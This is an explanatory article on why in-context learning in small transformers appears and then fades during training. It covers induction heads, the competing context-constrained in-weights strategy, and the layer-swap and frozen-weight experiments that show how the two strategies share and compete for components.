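# Competition and cooperation between learned strategies as an explanation of transient mechanisms in neural networks

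## Transient mechanisms and the puzzle they pose

A transient mechanism is a part of a neural network that forms during training, is useful for a while, and then fades even though the training data stay the same. Researchers have studied transient mechanisms mainly in transformers, the standard architecture for large language models (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025, *Speech and Language Processing*). They have focused mainly on in-context learning (ICL), the ability to solve a task from examples in the input without changing the network's weights. A small transformer can acquire ICL and lose it again within a single uninterrupted training run.

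In one family of explanations, the network has several strategies at once. A strategy is a way of solving the training task, and researchers distinguish strategies using test inputs on which they give different answers. The components that carry out a strategy make up its circuit. If two circuits share components, the growth of one may help the other form and later displace it. The strategy that dominates after very long training is the asymptotic strategy, and the puzzle concerns the earlier strategies.

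### Gradient descent, loss and checkpoints

A neural network computes its output from its input and a large set of adjustable numbers, the weights. Training needs a loss, a number that is high when the network's predictions are bad. In the labelling experiments below, the network gives a probability $p$ to the correct answer, and the loss is $-\log p$, averaged over a batch of examples (the cross-entropy loss). Gradient descent works out how the loss would change if each weight moved slightly, and then moves all the weights a small step in the direction that lowers it:

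$$w \leftarrow w - \eta\,\nabla L(w)$$

Here $w$ is the weights, $L$ is the loss and $\eta$ is the step size. A long run can repeat this step tens of millions of times. During the run, experimenters save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, and test them on kinds of input that never occurred in training. Without such tests they would miss a transient mechanism, because the training loss doesn't show how the network arrives at its answers.

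Each training step depends on the slope of the loss at the current weights (and, in the usual refinements, on recent slopes), not on where a much longer run would end up. The loss also stays above zero after every answer is right. A network that gives the correct label a probability of 0.9 has a loss of about 0.105 on that example, and at 0.99 the loss is about 0.010, though both count as correct. Training therefore keeps changing the weights long after accuracy has reached 100 percent, so one strategy can replace another that was already getting everything right.

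### The transformer and the induction circuit

A transformer reads a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words in a language model, and images and labels in most of the experiments below. The network turns each token into a vector. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes these vectors as a shared stream that every layer reads from and adds its result to, so the vector at each position is a running sum of what earlier layers have written. Each attention layer, which contains several attention heads working in parallel, is usually paired with a feedforward block (also known as an MLP), which processes each position separately.

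Only the heads move information between positions. For the token at position $i$, a head compares a query, computed from the vector $x_i$, with a key computed from the vector $x_j$ at every position up to that point. The better the match, the larger the attention weight $A_{ij}$. A softmax function keeps these weights positive and makes them add up to one. The head then adds

$$W_O \sum_j A_{ij}\, W_V x_j$$

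to the stream at position $i$, where the matrices $W_V$ and $W_O$ determine what the head copies and in what form it writes the copy down.

Space in the stream is limited. Elhage and colleagues point out that a single feedforward layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, and in a deep network dozens of such layers write into it. Circuits can therefore interfere with each other even if they share no components.

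The best-understood circuit for ICL consists of two heads in different layers. In the sequence A B C D A, the right continuation is B because B followed A the first time.

1. In an earlier layer, a previous-token head attends from each position to the one before it and writes that token's identity into the stream. The second position now carries "B, preceded by A", the third "C, preceded by B", and so on.
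2. In a later layer, an induction head forms a query from the final A. Its keys come from the "preceded by" part of each vector, so the best match is the second position.
3. The induction head copies the token at that position, B, to the end of the sequence, and the network's probability for B goes up.

One attention layer is not enough for this. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) explains that the second position contains B but nothing about A until the previous-token head acts, so a query from the final A has nothing to match there.

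The rule works for any A and B, even in sequences of random tokens, unlike a memorised table of word pairs. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", after which induction heads favour "sat on the mat". It also reports that knocking out induction heads in small models greatly reduced ICL. Its evidence for large models is mostly correlational, so inferring that a network uses induction heads because it learns in context is safer for the small transformers used in most work on transience. Since the circuit has two parts, a change in either is enough to disable it, and the other may well survive.

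### One task, two strategies

A network can also solve a task using associations that training has stored in its weights. This is called in-weights learning (IWL), and it is what supervised learning ordinarily produces. *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (Chan, Santoro and colleagues, 2022) compares IWL with in-context learning on a few-shot labelling task, where the input includes a handful of labelled examples. The task uses Omniglot, a collection of 1,623 handwritten characters from various alphabets, with 20 drawings of each. The network receives eight drawings, each followed by a numerical label, and must then predict the label of a ninth drawing, the query.

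Each character keeps the same label throughout training, so the network can memorise it. In sequences that Chan and colleagues call "bursty", three of the eight context drawings show the same character as the query, so the network can instead find a match and copy the label next to it. A second character also appears three times, so that the network can't simply give the most frequent label. The copying has the same form as the induction example, with a drawing as A and its label as B, except that the drawings usually differ, so the match is only approximate.

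Either strategy can produce a correct answer on a bursty training sequence, so the experimenters change the sequences at test time to tell the strategies apart. In the shortened examples below, each letter stands for a character.

| Sequence | Example | Right answer | Strategy that yields it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | X 23, Y 24, X 23, A 0, Y 24, X ? | 23 | ICL or IWL |
| ICL test | X 0, Y 1, X 0, Y 1, X ? | 0 | ICL only |
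| IWL test | A 0, C 2, F 5, Y 24, X ? | 23 | IWL only |

In the ICL test, each sequence randomly assigns the labels 0 and 1 to its two characters, so stored associations don't help and guessing is right 50 percent of the time. In the IWL test, the context contains no drawing of the query's character. The network has to choose among all the labels from training, and guessing is right about once in 1,600 tries.

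### The rise and fall of in-context learning

Chan and colleagues trained for about 500,000 steps, and ICL showed no sign of weakening when every training sequence was bursty. It did weaken in some other runs, but those included sequences whose context usually held no match for the query. Only IWL helps on such sequences, so a shift towards IWL was unsurprising.

*The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (Singh, Chan and colleagues, 2023) extended training to as many as 50 million steps. Its standard network had 12 layers and a 64-dimensional stream, and was trained on 1,600 characters. All the sequences were bursty, so ICL alone could have solved the whole task. Accuracy on the ICL test rose, peaked after the point where the earlier study had stopped, and then slowly declined. Meanwhile, accuracy on the IWL test rose slowly and the training loss kept falling.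 This was the first demonstration that ICL can disappear from a network even when it fully solves the training task.

The network lost the more flexible of its two abilities while its loss, the only quantity gradient descent minimizes, was still falling. This makes it hard to attribute the decline to a failed training run.

Repetition of the data is a less obvious possible explanation for the transience. Fifty million steps with 32 sequences each make 1.6 billion sequences, out of more than $10^{27}$ possible ones. (The paper gives 640 million, apparently a multiplication error, but this does not affect the conclusion.) Sequences therefore almost never repeated during training. But there were only 32,000 individual drawings, and in a full-length run each would serve as the query about 50,000 times, which gives the network ample opportunity to memorise its label.

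The effect persisted across several changes to the setup. Networks of different depths all lost ICL at roughly similar rates, and deeper networks did not reliably reach a higher peak. Using more characters slowed the decline but did not stop it. When Singh and colleagues replaced the drawings with token vectors from the LLaMa language models, ICL did not always emerge, but it faded whenever it did. They ran only two random seeds per experiment and trained no large language model, so the finding is firm for this kind of task but not established for others. Related evidence is encouraging but less direct. *Dual Process Learning* (Anand, Lepori and colleagues, 2024) found that BERT-style language models can use sentence structure to classify a never-seen token as a noun or adjective early in training but not at the end. In *Learning to grok* (He, Doshi and colleagues, 2024), a six-layer transformer's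 accuracy on new modular-arithmetic tasks rose and then fell.

### Why it appears and why it goes

Transient mechanisms raise two questions, and answering one does not necessarily answer the other. Why does a strategy appear at all if longer training will remove it? And why does a strategy disappear when it is useful and the task has not changed?

Gradient descent has no foresight, so a mechanism can form early even if another will eventually replace it. This does not fully answer the first question, because it does not explain why ICL in particular should form early. An induction circuit needs two heads in different layers to work together, and a previous-token head on its own contributes little to predicting the right label. It is therefore unclear why training would find that combination before memorising the labels. In 2023, Singh and colleagues suggested possible explanations, including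 quirks of the optimiser and initial weights that happened to favour ICL, but left them for later work to test.

Their proposed answer to the second question was more definite. The ICL and IWL circuits may compete for room in the residual stream, so that the IWL circuit takes room away from ICL as it grows. If so, ICL should suffer less in wider networks, which have a larger stream. In the experiments, ICL reached a higher peak in wider networks and declined more gently. Wider networks might simply be better at ICL, but when they were trained on data that only ICL could solve, the extra width brought no consistent benefit. This supports the competition explanation, although varying the width tests it only indirectly, and nobody had yet located the two circuits.

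Competition between the two strategies may explain why ICL fades, but it does not explain why ICL emerges. If anything, it makes the emergence harder to explain, because a rival that takes up shared capacity should make it more difficult for ICL to form, and this rival eventually prevails. *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2025) starts from this gap. ICL may emerge first because it is faster to learn, but we would then need to explain why a two-part circuit is learned so quickly.

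Competition is an incomplete answer even to the second question, because it implies that one strategy loses but doesn't identify which one. Singh and colleagues conjectured in 2023 that ICL loses because softmax attention always leaves some weight on the wrong positions. The copied label is therefore never quite clean, and a loss that rewards ever greater confidence would come to favour stored labels. The outcome also depends on more than the data, since a penalty on large weights seemed to let ICL persist.

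A full explanation therefore requires tests to identify which strategies compete. In the smaller network that the 2025 paper examined, "IWL" turned out to be too simple a label for the lasting strategy. It was a hybrid, context-constrained in-weights learning (CIWL), which uses stored associations to choose among the labels present in the input. Transience may not require competing strategies at all. *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning* (2026) describes a network that moves towards the memorising solution from the start. Partway there, it has learned only the simpler components of that solution, which happen to approximate the general one. On this view, the early ability is a stage of underfitting, and no second circuit is needed to displace it.

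Explaining a transient mechanism by rivalry between strategies requires identifying which components they share and which they compete for. Two strategies could use the same attention head for the same purpose, need one head to do two incompatible things, or compete for space in the residual stream. The first could help both strategies form, while the other two could only hinder them. Accuracy alone is not enough to distinguish these cases, so researchers have to intervene on the circuits themselves.

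The explanation also needs a rule for which strategy wins at each point in training, and the rule must cover runs without transient mechanisms. In the Omniglot experiments, ICL never emerged when a few characters made up most of the data, and under a milder imbalance it emerged late and declined slowly. He et al. found a similarly narrow range of conditions for transience in modular arithmetic. Their six-layer network mostly memorised when trained on few tasks and kept the general solution when trained on many. At an intermediate number, 256, the general solution emerged and then declined. Networks with four or two layers did not show this rise and fall.

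## Which parts the two strategies share in a small transformer

To find out which components ICL shares with the strategy that replaces it, researchers need a network small enough to examine head by head. In their 2025 paper on strategy coopetition, Singh and colleagues reproduced the rise and fall of ICL in a transformer with two attention layers, the minimum for an induction circuit, and no feedforward blocks. Its residual stream has 64 dimensions, and each layer has eight heads of eight dimensions each.

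They also shortened each sequence to five tokens: a drawing and its label, a second drawing and its label, and a query drawing whose label the network must predict. One of the two context drawings always belongs to the same class as the query. As before, labels stay fixed throughout training, so both ICL and stored associations work. Flipping and rotating the 1,623 Omniglot characters gave 12,984 classes, and a random 12,800 of these were used for training. With 20 drawings (exemplars) per class, that makes 256,000 images. ResNet18, an existing image-recognition network, turns each drawing into a vector for the transformer.

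### Four tests for three strategies

The 2023 experiments tested for ICL and IWL, and accuracy on the IWL test stayed low even in 12-layer networks. Singh's doctoral thesis (2025), *Learning dynamics of emergent in-context learning in transformers*, which includes the coopetition work, explains why those two tests were not enough. When all the training data are bursty, the correct label is always in the context during training, but not in the IWL test. A network could have learned which label goes with which character and still fail the test if it can use that knowledge only to choose among the labels in the context.

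The new tests, CIWL and Flip, allow for this possibility. Suppose classes X, Y and Z have the labels 24, 37 and 41 during training, and the query is a drawing of X. The table shows the answer each strategy would produce if the network used only that strategy.

| Sequence | Example | Counted as right | ICL | CIWL | Pure IWL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | X 24, Y 37, X ? | 24 | 24 | 24 | 24 |
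| ICL test | X 0, Y 1, X ? | 0 | 0 | 0 or 1 | 24 |
| IWL test | Y 37, Z 41, X ? | 24 | 37 or 41 | 37 or 41 | 24 |
| CIWL test | Y 37, Z 24, X ? | 24 | 37 or 24 | 24 | 24 |
| Flip test | X 37, Y 24, X ? | 37 | 37 | 24 | 24 |

Where the table lists two answers, the strategy provides no basis for choosing between them. In the CIWL test, for example, neither drawing in the context matches the query, so ICL does no better than chance. CIWL succeeds because 24 is in the context, even though it now follows a drawing of Z.

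For the ICL, CIWL and Flip tests, Singh and colleagues compare only the network's probabilities for the two labels in the context, so guessing scores 0.5. A high ICL score means the network can use a pairing it has never encountered before. A high CIWL score means it can pick out the stored label without a matching drawing. The network may have both abilities at once, so the Flip test measures which one prevails when they favor different labels. A Flip score of 1 means the network always follows the context, 0 means it always follows the stored association, and 0.5 means the two are in balance. Because the Flip score is relative, it could fall either because ICL has weakened or because CIWL has grown stronger, and the other two scores are needed to tell which.

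Pure IWL would give the same answers as CIWL on the CIWL and Flip tests. The IWL test distinguishes them, because CIWL can't produce a label that is missing from the context. On this test the network has to choose among all 12,800 labels, so a random guess is right about 0.008 percent of the time.

### The shift from ICL to CIWL

Early in training the scores are flat. Then the layer-2 heads of the induction circuit form, the ICL score rises, and the Flip score climbs to a peak, when ICL determines most of the answers. From about 3 million to about 20 million training sequences (roughly 94,000 to 625,000 steps), the network has both strategies. Over this period the Flip score falls through 0.5 towards 0, the CIWL score approaches 1, and ICL fades. Changing the random order of the data made almost no difference to the curves, and changing the initial weights shifted their timing but not their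 overall shape.

One strategy therefore replaces the other gradually, and any explanation has to allow for both operating side by side in a very small network for millions of sequences.

Pure IWL plays almost no part in this network, and the strategy that displaces ICL is CIWL. In a run 16 times as long, accuracy on the IWL test ended at 0.08 percent, which is ten times the chance level but could be noise. To look for weaker traces, Singh and colleagues switched off every attention head, so that the query's vector went straight to the output without any information from the context. The network still ranked the right label above the wrong one in 62.5 percent of CIWL sequences, so it stores a weak association between drawings and labels outside the heads. When they removed only this direct path and left the heads' computations as they were, CIWL accuracy fell only from 98.7 to 96.7 percent,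 so CIWL depends almost entirely on the heads.

### How CIWL works at the end of training

By the end of training, the layer-2 heads attend from the query mainly to the label its class had during training, regardless of which drawing comes before that label. In the CIWL example above, they attend from X to 24 even though 24 follows a drawing of Z. They then copy the label to the output.

Singh and colleagues call these heads skip-trigram copiers. A skip-trigram, a term from Elhage and colleagues (2021), is a pattern of three tokens that need not be adjacent. Here the pattern is 24, then later X, then 24 again as the prediction. The link between 24 and X comes from the weights, but the strategy is "context-constrained" because a head can attend to 24 only if 24 is in the context.

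An attention pattern does not prove that a head copies what it attends to, so the experimenters tested this. They took one layer-2 head at a time, made it the only active head in that layer, and set its attention by hand, splitting it between the right and the wrong label in varying proportions. For every layer-2 head, the network's answers over 5,000 CIWL sequences followed the split almost perfectly, so each head copies whichever label it attends to.

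Layer 1 contributes less directly. Singh and colleagues removed its output from one part of the computation at a time and measured accuracy on the CIWL test, where guessing gives 50 percent.

| Where layer 1's output is missing | CIWL accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nowhere (intact network) | 98.7% |
| Direct path to the final output | 98.5% |
| Layer-2 queries | 95.4% |
| Layer-2 values | 59.3% |
| Layer-2 keys | 57.5% |

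Layer 1 affects the output almost entirely through layer 2, which builds its keys and values (which set where its heads attend and what they copy) from what layer 1 has written. These keys and values come from the context positions, while the relevant query comes from the final drawing. Layer 1 therefore matters for what it writes at the labels in the context, and hardly at all for its effect on the query drawing.

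This dependence is odd, because CIWL doesn't need a second layer. When Singh and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer on the same data, it learned skip-trigram copying just as well but never acquired ICL. The ablations therefore show how this trained network works, not what CIWL requires. An induction circuit, which does need the earlier layer, also relies on that layer for its keys and values. Singh and colleagues took this similarity as a hint that the two strategies might share some parts.

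### Swapping layers between checkpoints

The test combines two halves of the network from different moments in a single training run. The first half consists of the embedding, which turns tokens into vectors, and layer 1. The second half consists of layer 2 and the unembedding, which turns the final vector into a probability for each label. The combined network is tested without further training. Both halves have to come from the same run because separately initialised networks may encode the same information along different directions in the residual stream.

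In one set of swaps, each checkpoint keeps its own first half and receives the second half from the end of training. Apart from the flat period at the start, the combined networks' scores closely follow the original curves, with ICL and the later shift to CIWL appearing when they did in the original network. The final layer 2 can therefore still do its part of ICL if it gets its input from an earlier layer 1, even though it comes from a network that answers the Flip test with stored labels. If ICL had faded because layer 2 lost the ability to match the query or copy a label, the combined networks would have failed at ICL throughout.

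The opposite swap fixes layer 1 at one checkpoint and combines it with layer 2 from each later checkpoint. The scores barely change across these later checkpoints. If layer 1 comes from the period when ICL was dominant, the combined network keeps using ICL however much longer layer 2 has trained, so the later changes in layer 2 are not enough to cause the switch.

Together, the two results show that the change is in the first half of the network. They do not separate the contribution of the layer-1 heads from that of the embedding, because each swap moves both. The attention patterns show that the layer-1 heads change. At a label's position, these heads at first attend largely to the previous token, which is the drawing, and later to the label itself. These two tokens receive most of the attention at the label positions, and the patterns look similar on training and test sequences.

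Disabling heads confirms that previous-token attention matters for ICL. In the main run, three of the eight layer-1 heads supplied the information about the previous token, and switching them off around the ICL peak reduced the ICL score to chance. But when Singh and colleagues retrained the network from the same initial weights with those three heads disabled throughout, ICL still emerged, slightly later than before, and then faded a little more slowly. When they instead prevented every layer-1 head from attending to the previous token, ICL never emerged, while CIWL developed much as it had in the main run.

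The two strategies therefore share layer 2 and compete in layer 1. The heads that most researchers would identify as induction heads remain after the network loses ICL and become part of a different strategy. Finding such heads in a trained network is thus weak evidence that it still uses ICL, at least without checking what layer 1 supplies to them.

The swaps identify each layer's role by measuring what it contributes at checkpoints from ordinary training. As Singh acknowledges in the thesis, they can't show how the development of one layer affected the development of the other. Both strategies could use layer 2 without either having helped the other form. Separate experiments, including training on data that only ICL can solve, address that possibility.

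### How one layer can serve both strategies

The same layer-2 heads can follow the context at one stage and stored associations at another. On Flip sequences, their attention shifts during training from the label that ICL would choose to the one that CIWL would choose. The swaps imply that this shift comes mostly from a change in the heads' inputs.

In the ICL phase, the layer-2 heads compare the query with the drawing that layer 1 has recorded at each label's position. Singh and colleagues believe that in the CIWL phase, layer 1 instead learns to produce a typical drawing, or prototype, from the label itself. The layer-2 heads could then make the same kind of comparison, but the drawing-like vector at each label would come from layer 1's weights instead of the context.

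The Flip sequence X 37, Y 24, X ? shows the difference:

1. Under ICL, layer 1 adds information about the drawing of X to the vector for 37, and information about the drawing of Y to the vector for 24. The query X matches the vector for 37, so layer 2 copies 37.
2. Under CIWL, layer 1 adds a prototype of Y to the vector for 37, since 37 is Y's stored label, and a prototype of X to the vector for 24. The query X now matches the vector for 24, so layer 2 copies 24.

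The general formula for an attention head shows why the two roles conflict. If $x_j$ is the vector for a label and $x_{j-1}$ the vector for the drawing before it, then the output of layer 1 at the label's position is approximately

$$x_j + \sum_{h=1}^{8} W_O^h W_V^h \left(A^h_{j,j-1}\,x_{j-1} + A^h_{jj}\,x_j\right)$$

Here $h$ indexes the heads, and the formula omits a normalising step and the small amount of attention that goes elsewhere. Since a head's attention weights add up to one, a single head can't attend fully to both the label and the drawing. In a layer with eight heads, some can attend to the label and others to the drawing, or individual heads can split their attention between the two, which would allow both strategies to coexist for a time.

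The prototype idea fits the swap results well. It also explains why removing layer 1 from the keys is so damaging, since layer 2 would have little to match the query against without prototypes. The idea is less helpful for the values. A label's identity is already present at its own position before layer 1 acts, and a one-layer network copies it from there without difficulty, so it is not obvious why layer 2 should need layer 1 to copy the label. Singh and colleagues could not verify the prototypes directly, because the heads may encode them along arbitrary directions and each association may be spread over several heads.

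Singh's thesis describes the induction circuit as three sub-circuits and finds that ICL shares two of them with CIWL, the lasting strategy. Both are in layer 2, where one matches the query to a label's position and the other copies the label. The strategies probably share this much because CIWL is a hybrid that, like ICL, has to find its answer in the context and copy it. A strategy that ignored the context would need neither operation.

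*Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (2026) reports a result consistent with this in a simpler network. The network is a two-layer transformer with one head per layer, trained to predict the second token of a pair that appeared earlier in the sequence. Its learned weights are concentrated in four components. Three form an induction head, and the fourth implements IWL by mapping the current token directly to its memorised partner. The two strategies share no components, yet the induction head emerges later than it would if only ICL could solve the task. Strategies in a two-layer transformer can therefore compete without sharing circuitry, though the only effect the study finds here is a delay to ICL.

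### Limits of the circuit analysis

The least certain part of the analysis is how the network stores associations for 12,800 labels when each layer has only eight heads of eight dimensions. Singh and colleagues suggest that the layer-2 heads hold the skip-trigrams in superposition, meaning that many associations overlap in the same few dimensions and each one is spread across several heads.

Several observations support superposition but do not establish it, and the researchers themselves call the suggestion somewhat speculative. The heads look almost identical on average, but they can behave quite differently on the same sequence. Their average attention to the right label also levels off at around 0.8. Sharpening one head's attention improved its accuracy when the other heads were inactive, but doing the same with all the heads active often lowered overall accuracy. The heads' contributions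 therefore do not simply add up, although they did in an earlier study by the same group that used only 50 classes.

In the small network, ICL emerged only when the network learned a separate vector for each position in the sequence. It did not emerge with fixed sinusoidal position vectors, which the 2023 experiments had used in larger networks, or with rotary embeddings, which encode position by rotating queries and keys. Singh and colleagues suspect that a two-layer network has trouble forming previous-token heads without learned position vectors. If they are right, the failure is a weakness of small networks and has little to do with the competition between strategies.

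Whether ICL emerges also depends on the training data. With 1,600 classes and 20 drawings of each, ICL emerged only weakly and never became dominant. With the same number of classes but five drawings of each, it did not emerge at all, and pure IWL grew somewhat stronger late in training. The finding that the two strategies share layer 2 therefore applies to networks trained on many classes, where CIWL forms slowly enough for ICL to appear first.

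Feedforward blocks are a more serious difficulty, since practical transformers nearly always have them. When Singh and colleagues added them to the two-layer network, results in the main setting were similar. But with 12,800 classes and five drawings of each, ICL faded and later returned, which it had not done in the corresponding attention-only network. With few classes and few drawings, pure IWL also became much stronger, possibly because feedforward blocks are well suited to storing associations. Because ICL returned, it is hard to say which strategy is asymptotic in such networks, so the researchers limited their main circuit analysis to the attention-only version.

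## How the lasting strategy helps the temporary one to form

To find out whether ICL or CIWL helped the other to form, researchers have to change the training and see whether a strategy then forms sooner, later or not at all. The layer swaps can't show this because they only recombine weights from a finished training run.

*What needs to go right for an induction head?* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2024) introduced a method called clamping, which holds part of the network's computation fixed throughout training while gradient descent adjusts everything else. If the rest of the network then learns much faster, its progress had depended on the part that is now fixed. Measurements on checkpoints from an ordinary run can miss this dependence. In those measurements, an induction circuit's ability to copy a label seemed to appear suddenly, but when attention was clamped to the right label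 throughout training, copying improved smoothly from the first steps. The sudden jump therefore came from the way copying interacts with other parts of the circuit.

### Data that only one strategy can solve

For their 2025 paper on strategy coopetition, Singh and colleagues made two variants of their standard training data, each ruling out one of the two strategies. In the examples below, the classes X, Y and Z again have the stored labels 24, 37 and 41.

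| Training data | Example | Right answer | ICL | CIWL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | X 24, Y 37, X ? | 24 | works | works |
| ICL-only | X 41, Y 24, X ? | 41 | works | fails |
| CIWL-only | Y 37, Z 24, X ? | 24 | fails | works |

Each ICL-only sequence reassigns the labels of its classes. Class X might have label 41 in one sequence and 37 in the next, so the network has no lasting association to store. CIWL-only sequences have the same form as the CIWL test.

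Learning stalled on ICL-only data, even though ICL has no competing strategy there. The loss reached a plateau at about $\log 2 \approx 0.69$, the loss of a network that gives each of the two labels in the context a probability of one half. The network had learned that the answer is one of those two labels, but not how to tell which. Singh and colleagues followed training on these data for about 60 million sequences. On the standard data, ICL was around its peak between roughly 3 million and 15 million sequences.

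The 2024 clamping experiments suggest that the plateau occurs because the three parts of an induction circuit (the previous-token head, matching and copying) are each of little use without the others. The slope of the loss is therefore nearly flat at first, and gradient descent makes slow progress.

A network can eventually leave the plateau, though. In 2024, Singh and colleagues trained a similar two-layer network on data that only ICL could solve, with 50 classes, one drawing per class and five labels. The network went through the same plateau, left it abruptly within a run of about a million sequences, and reached 99.99 percent accuracy. Adding classes delayed the matching operation, and adding labels delayed the copying operation. The 2025 experiment had 12,800 classes with 20 drawings each, so one would expect a much longer delay.

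Other work also finds that ICL can form unaided. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* shows that, in a modified transformer trained on a minimal task, the time an induction head takes to emerge grows with the square of the context length. Ku, Griffiths and Chan (2025), in *An evolutionary perspective on modes of learning in Transformers*, trained a four-layer transformer on Omniglot drawings with only two possible labels. Even when they reshuffled the labels at every training step, so that nothing was worth memorising, the network learned ICL and accumulated far less loss over training than a network that had to memorise fixed labels.

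According to the abstract of the 2025 paper, ICL in its setup "can only be enabled through the simultaneous slow development of asymptotic CIWL". The evidence supports the weaker claim that, with this many classes, ICL forms quickly only when the data also permit CIWL.

### Learning ICL with a finished CIWL layer

The difference between standard and ICL-only data suggests that CIWL helps ICL but doesn't show how. The obvious candidate is layer 2, which the two strategies share. To test this, Singh and colleagues took layer 2 and the unembedding from the end of the standard run, when the network relied on CIWL. When they froze these weights in a new network and trained only the embedding and layer 1 on ICL-only data, this time ICL formed quickly.

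This goes further than the layer swaps because here gradient descent had to build the previous-token heads. In the swaps where the final layer 2 performed ICL, layer 1 came from a checkpoint that already had them. With matching and copying already in place, recording the previous drawing lowers the loss immediately, so the flat stretch largely disappears.

The frozen weights came from a network that had switched to CIWL after relying mainly on ICL for millions of sequences. Its layer 2 might have kept something from that earlier period. If so, the experiment would show only that the remains of one ICL circuit help to build another. This is a problem of path dependence, because the final weights can depend on the strategies the network used earlier in training as well as on its final strategy.

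### Weights with no history of ICL

For the stricter version, Singh and colleagues first trained a network on CIWL-only data. ICL can't solve these sequences, so this training did not reward building an induction circuit. They then took layer 2 and the unembedding from checkpoints from this run, froze them as before, and trained the rest of the network on ICL-only data. Any help to ICL therefore had to come from weights trained only on CIWL data.

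Weights from CIWL-only training helped ICL form, but only if they came from checkpoints between about 9.8 million and 31.5 million sequences, a range found by binary search. ICL did not form with weights from earlier or later checkpoints.

The early checkpoints failed because their layer 2 had not yet learned to match or copy and, being frozen, couldn't learn to do so later. Such a network is worse off than one that starts from scratch with all its weights free. For the late checkpoints, Singh and colleagues suggest that layer 2 had become too specialised. This is plausible because training on CIWL-only data does not reinforce layer 2's ability to match the query to a drawing recorded from the context. Layer 2 only has to work with whatever layer 1 produces from the labels, so the two layers may develop an encoding that works only for stored associations.

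Layer 2 from the very end of the standard run still supported ICL, but layer 2 from late in the CIWL-only run did not, so the worry about path dependence was justified. Either the ICL phase or the standard data, in which a matching drawing is always available, kept layer 2 reusable in the standard run. Singh and colleagues also trained a network on standard data with ICL blocked from the start, which could separate these possibilities. If the final layer 2 from that run also supported ICL in a new network, the data would be responsible.

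The stricter test supports a narrower claim. Partly trained CIWL weights can supply the layer-2 half of an induction circuit even if they were never part of one, but fully trained weights can do so only if they come from certain kinds of training run.

### Why ICL does not appear once CIWL has formed

In another set of experiments, Singh and colleagues took checkpoints from the CIWL-only run and continued training all the weights on the standard data, which permit both strategies. When training resumed from early checkpoints, the network developed ICL for a while before CIWL took over, much as in an ordinary run. When it resumed from later checkpoints, the network kept using CIWL and ICL never emerged.

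The late failures here seem to have occurred because the network had too little to gain from ICL, rather than because of the same overspecialised layer 2. The plotted runs cover about 25 million sequences in total, including the CIWL-only part, so even the latest starting points come before the 31.5-million mark at which frozen layer-2 weights stopped being useful. Layer 2 was also free to change in these runs.

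The loss on each example shows how large the difference can be. If $z$ is the score the network gives the correct label before the softmax turns scores into probabilities, and $p$ is the resulting probability, then

$$\frac{\partial(-\log p)}{\partial z} = -(1-p)$$

At $p = 0.5$ the push towards a higher score has size 0.5, and at $p = 0.99$ it has size 0.01, fifty times smaller. A network that is still guessing between two labels therefore gets a strong push towards any circuit that can tell them apart. Once CIWL answers correctly with high confidence, previous-token heads can add very little, and the small improvement that remains tends to favour CIWL.

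This fits what happens when stored associations are easy to learn. In 2022 experiments by Chan and colleagues, networks trained on some kinds of data memorised the labels early and never developed ICL. *Softmax ≥ Linear* (2025) reports a similar result for a different classification task. In some settings, its transformer seems to find the in-weights solution immediately, and accuracy from ICL stays low. In other settings, ICL emerges and later fades.

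Ku and colleagues directly varied how hard it was to memorise the data. With all 1,623 Omniglot characters, their network strongly favoured ICL at first. With only 100 characters, it began with IWL and switched to ICL later. Their data differed from those in the coopetition experiments, because 5 percent of the context labels were wrong and the stored labels changed very slowly. Still, the result supports the idea that ICL leads early because the alternative is slow. It also makes it hard to call ICL "fast" without specifying what it is competing with.

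### Three conditions for a temporary strategy

Singh and colleagues conclude that ICL emerges in their network, even though CIWL eventually replaces it, because ICL meets three conditions: it is useful, it lies near the network's path to CIWL, and it forms faster than CIWL.

Shared parts make a strategy easier to learn, but the strategy must also be useful on the training data. The standard data is designed to make ICL useful. A network trained on CIWL-only data builds a layer 2 that could support ICL, but ICL isn't useful on that data, so training doesn't favor adding the previous-token heads.

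Frozen-weight experiments provide the evidence that ICL lies near the path to CIWL. For about 20 million sequences of CIWL-only training, the network can reach ICL when only half of it is trainable. This applies to two-layer networks in particular; the one-layer transformer reached CIWL without getting near ICL. Whether ICL lies near the path therefore depends on the network as well as on the two strategies.

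ICL probably meets the speed condition only with help from CIWL, which would explain why it stalls on ICL-only data. CIWL consists of general machinery in layer 2, which matches and copies, and a large store of associations between 12,800 classes and their labels. The general machinery seems to become usable well before the store is complete. At that point ICL needs only a few previous-token heads, which apply the same rule to every class, while CIWL still has thousands of associations to learn. ICL can then overtake CIWL, even though CIWL made it easy to learn. This account goes a little beyond what the experiments measured, but it explains how CIWL can be a precondition for fast ICL and still be the slower of the two.

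The conditions also account for some of the runs in which ICL fails. Singh and colleagues suggest that with few classes CIWL forms too quickly, which would violate the speed condition. They did not measure how quickly layer 2 became reusable in those runs, so slow or missing help could also have contributed. They also did not show that every strategy meeting all three conditions will emerge. The conditions summarise one case well, but researchers would need to study other pairs of strategies to find out whether they hold generally.

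### Two explanations the experiments ruled out

A simpler explanation for the early appearance of ICL is that the network has to learn it before it can learn CIWL. The later disappearance of ICL would then be unsurprising, since the network would no longer need it once CIWL had formed. The CIWL-only run and the one-layer network count against this explanation, since both learn CIWL without ICL. But standard data might be different. Perhaps CIWL can form without ICL only when ICL is of no use.

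When Singh and colleagues trained a network on standard data with previous-token attention blocked, CIWL developed almost as usual without ICL. This shows that ICL, though near the path to CIWL, is not a necessary step towards it.

ICL might also emerge early by luck. A network starts with random weights, so some of its heads may happen to resemble parts of an induction circuit, which would put the network close to ICL from the start. This idea resembles the "lottery ticket" hypothesis, which says that a large network contains small subnetworks that learn well because of their lucky initial weights.

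Evidence against this comes from a run in which Singh and colleagues disabled the three previous-token heads (heads 1, 4 and 7) from the start. ICL still emerged from the same initial weights with only a small delay, so other heads had evidently taken over their function.

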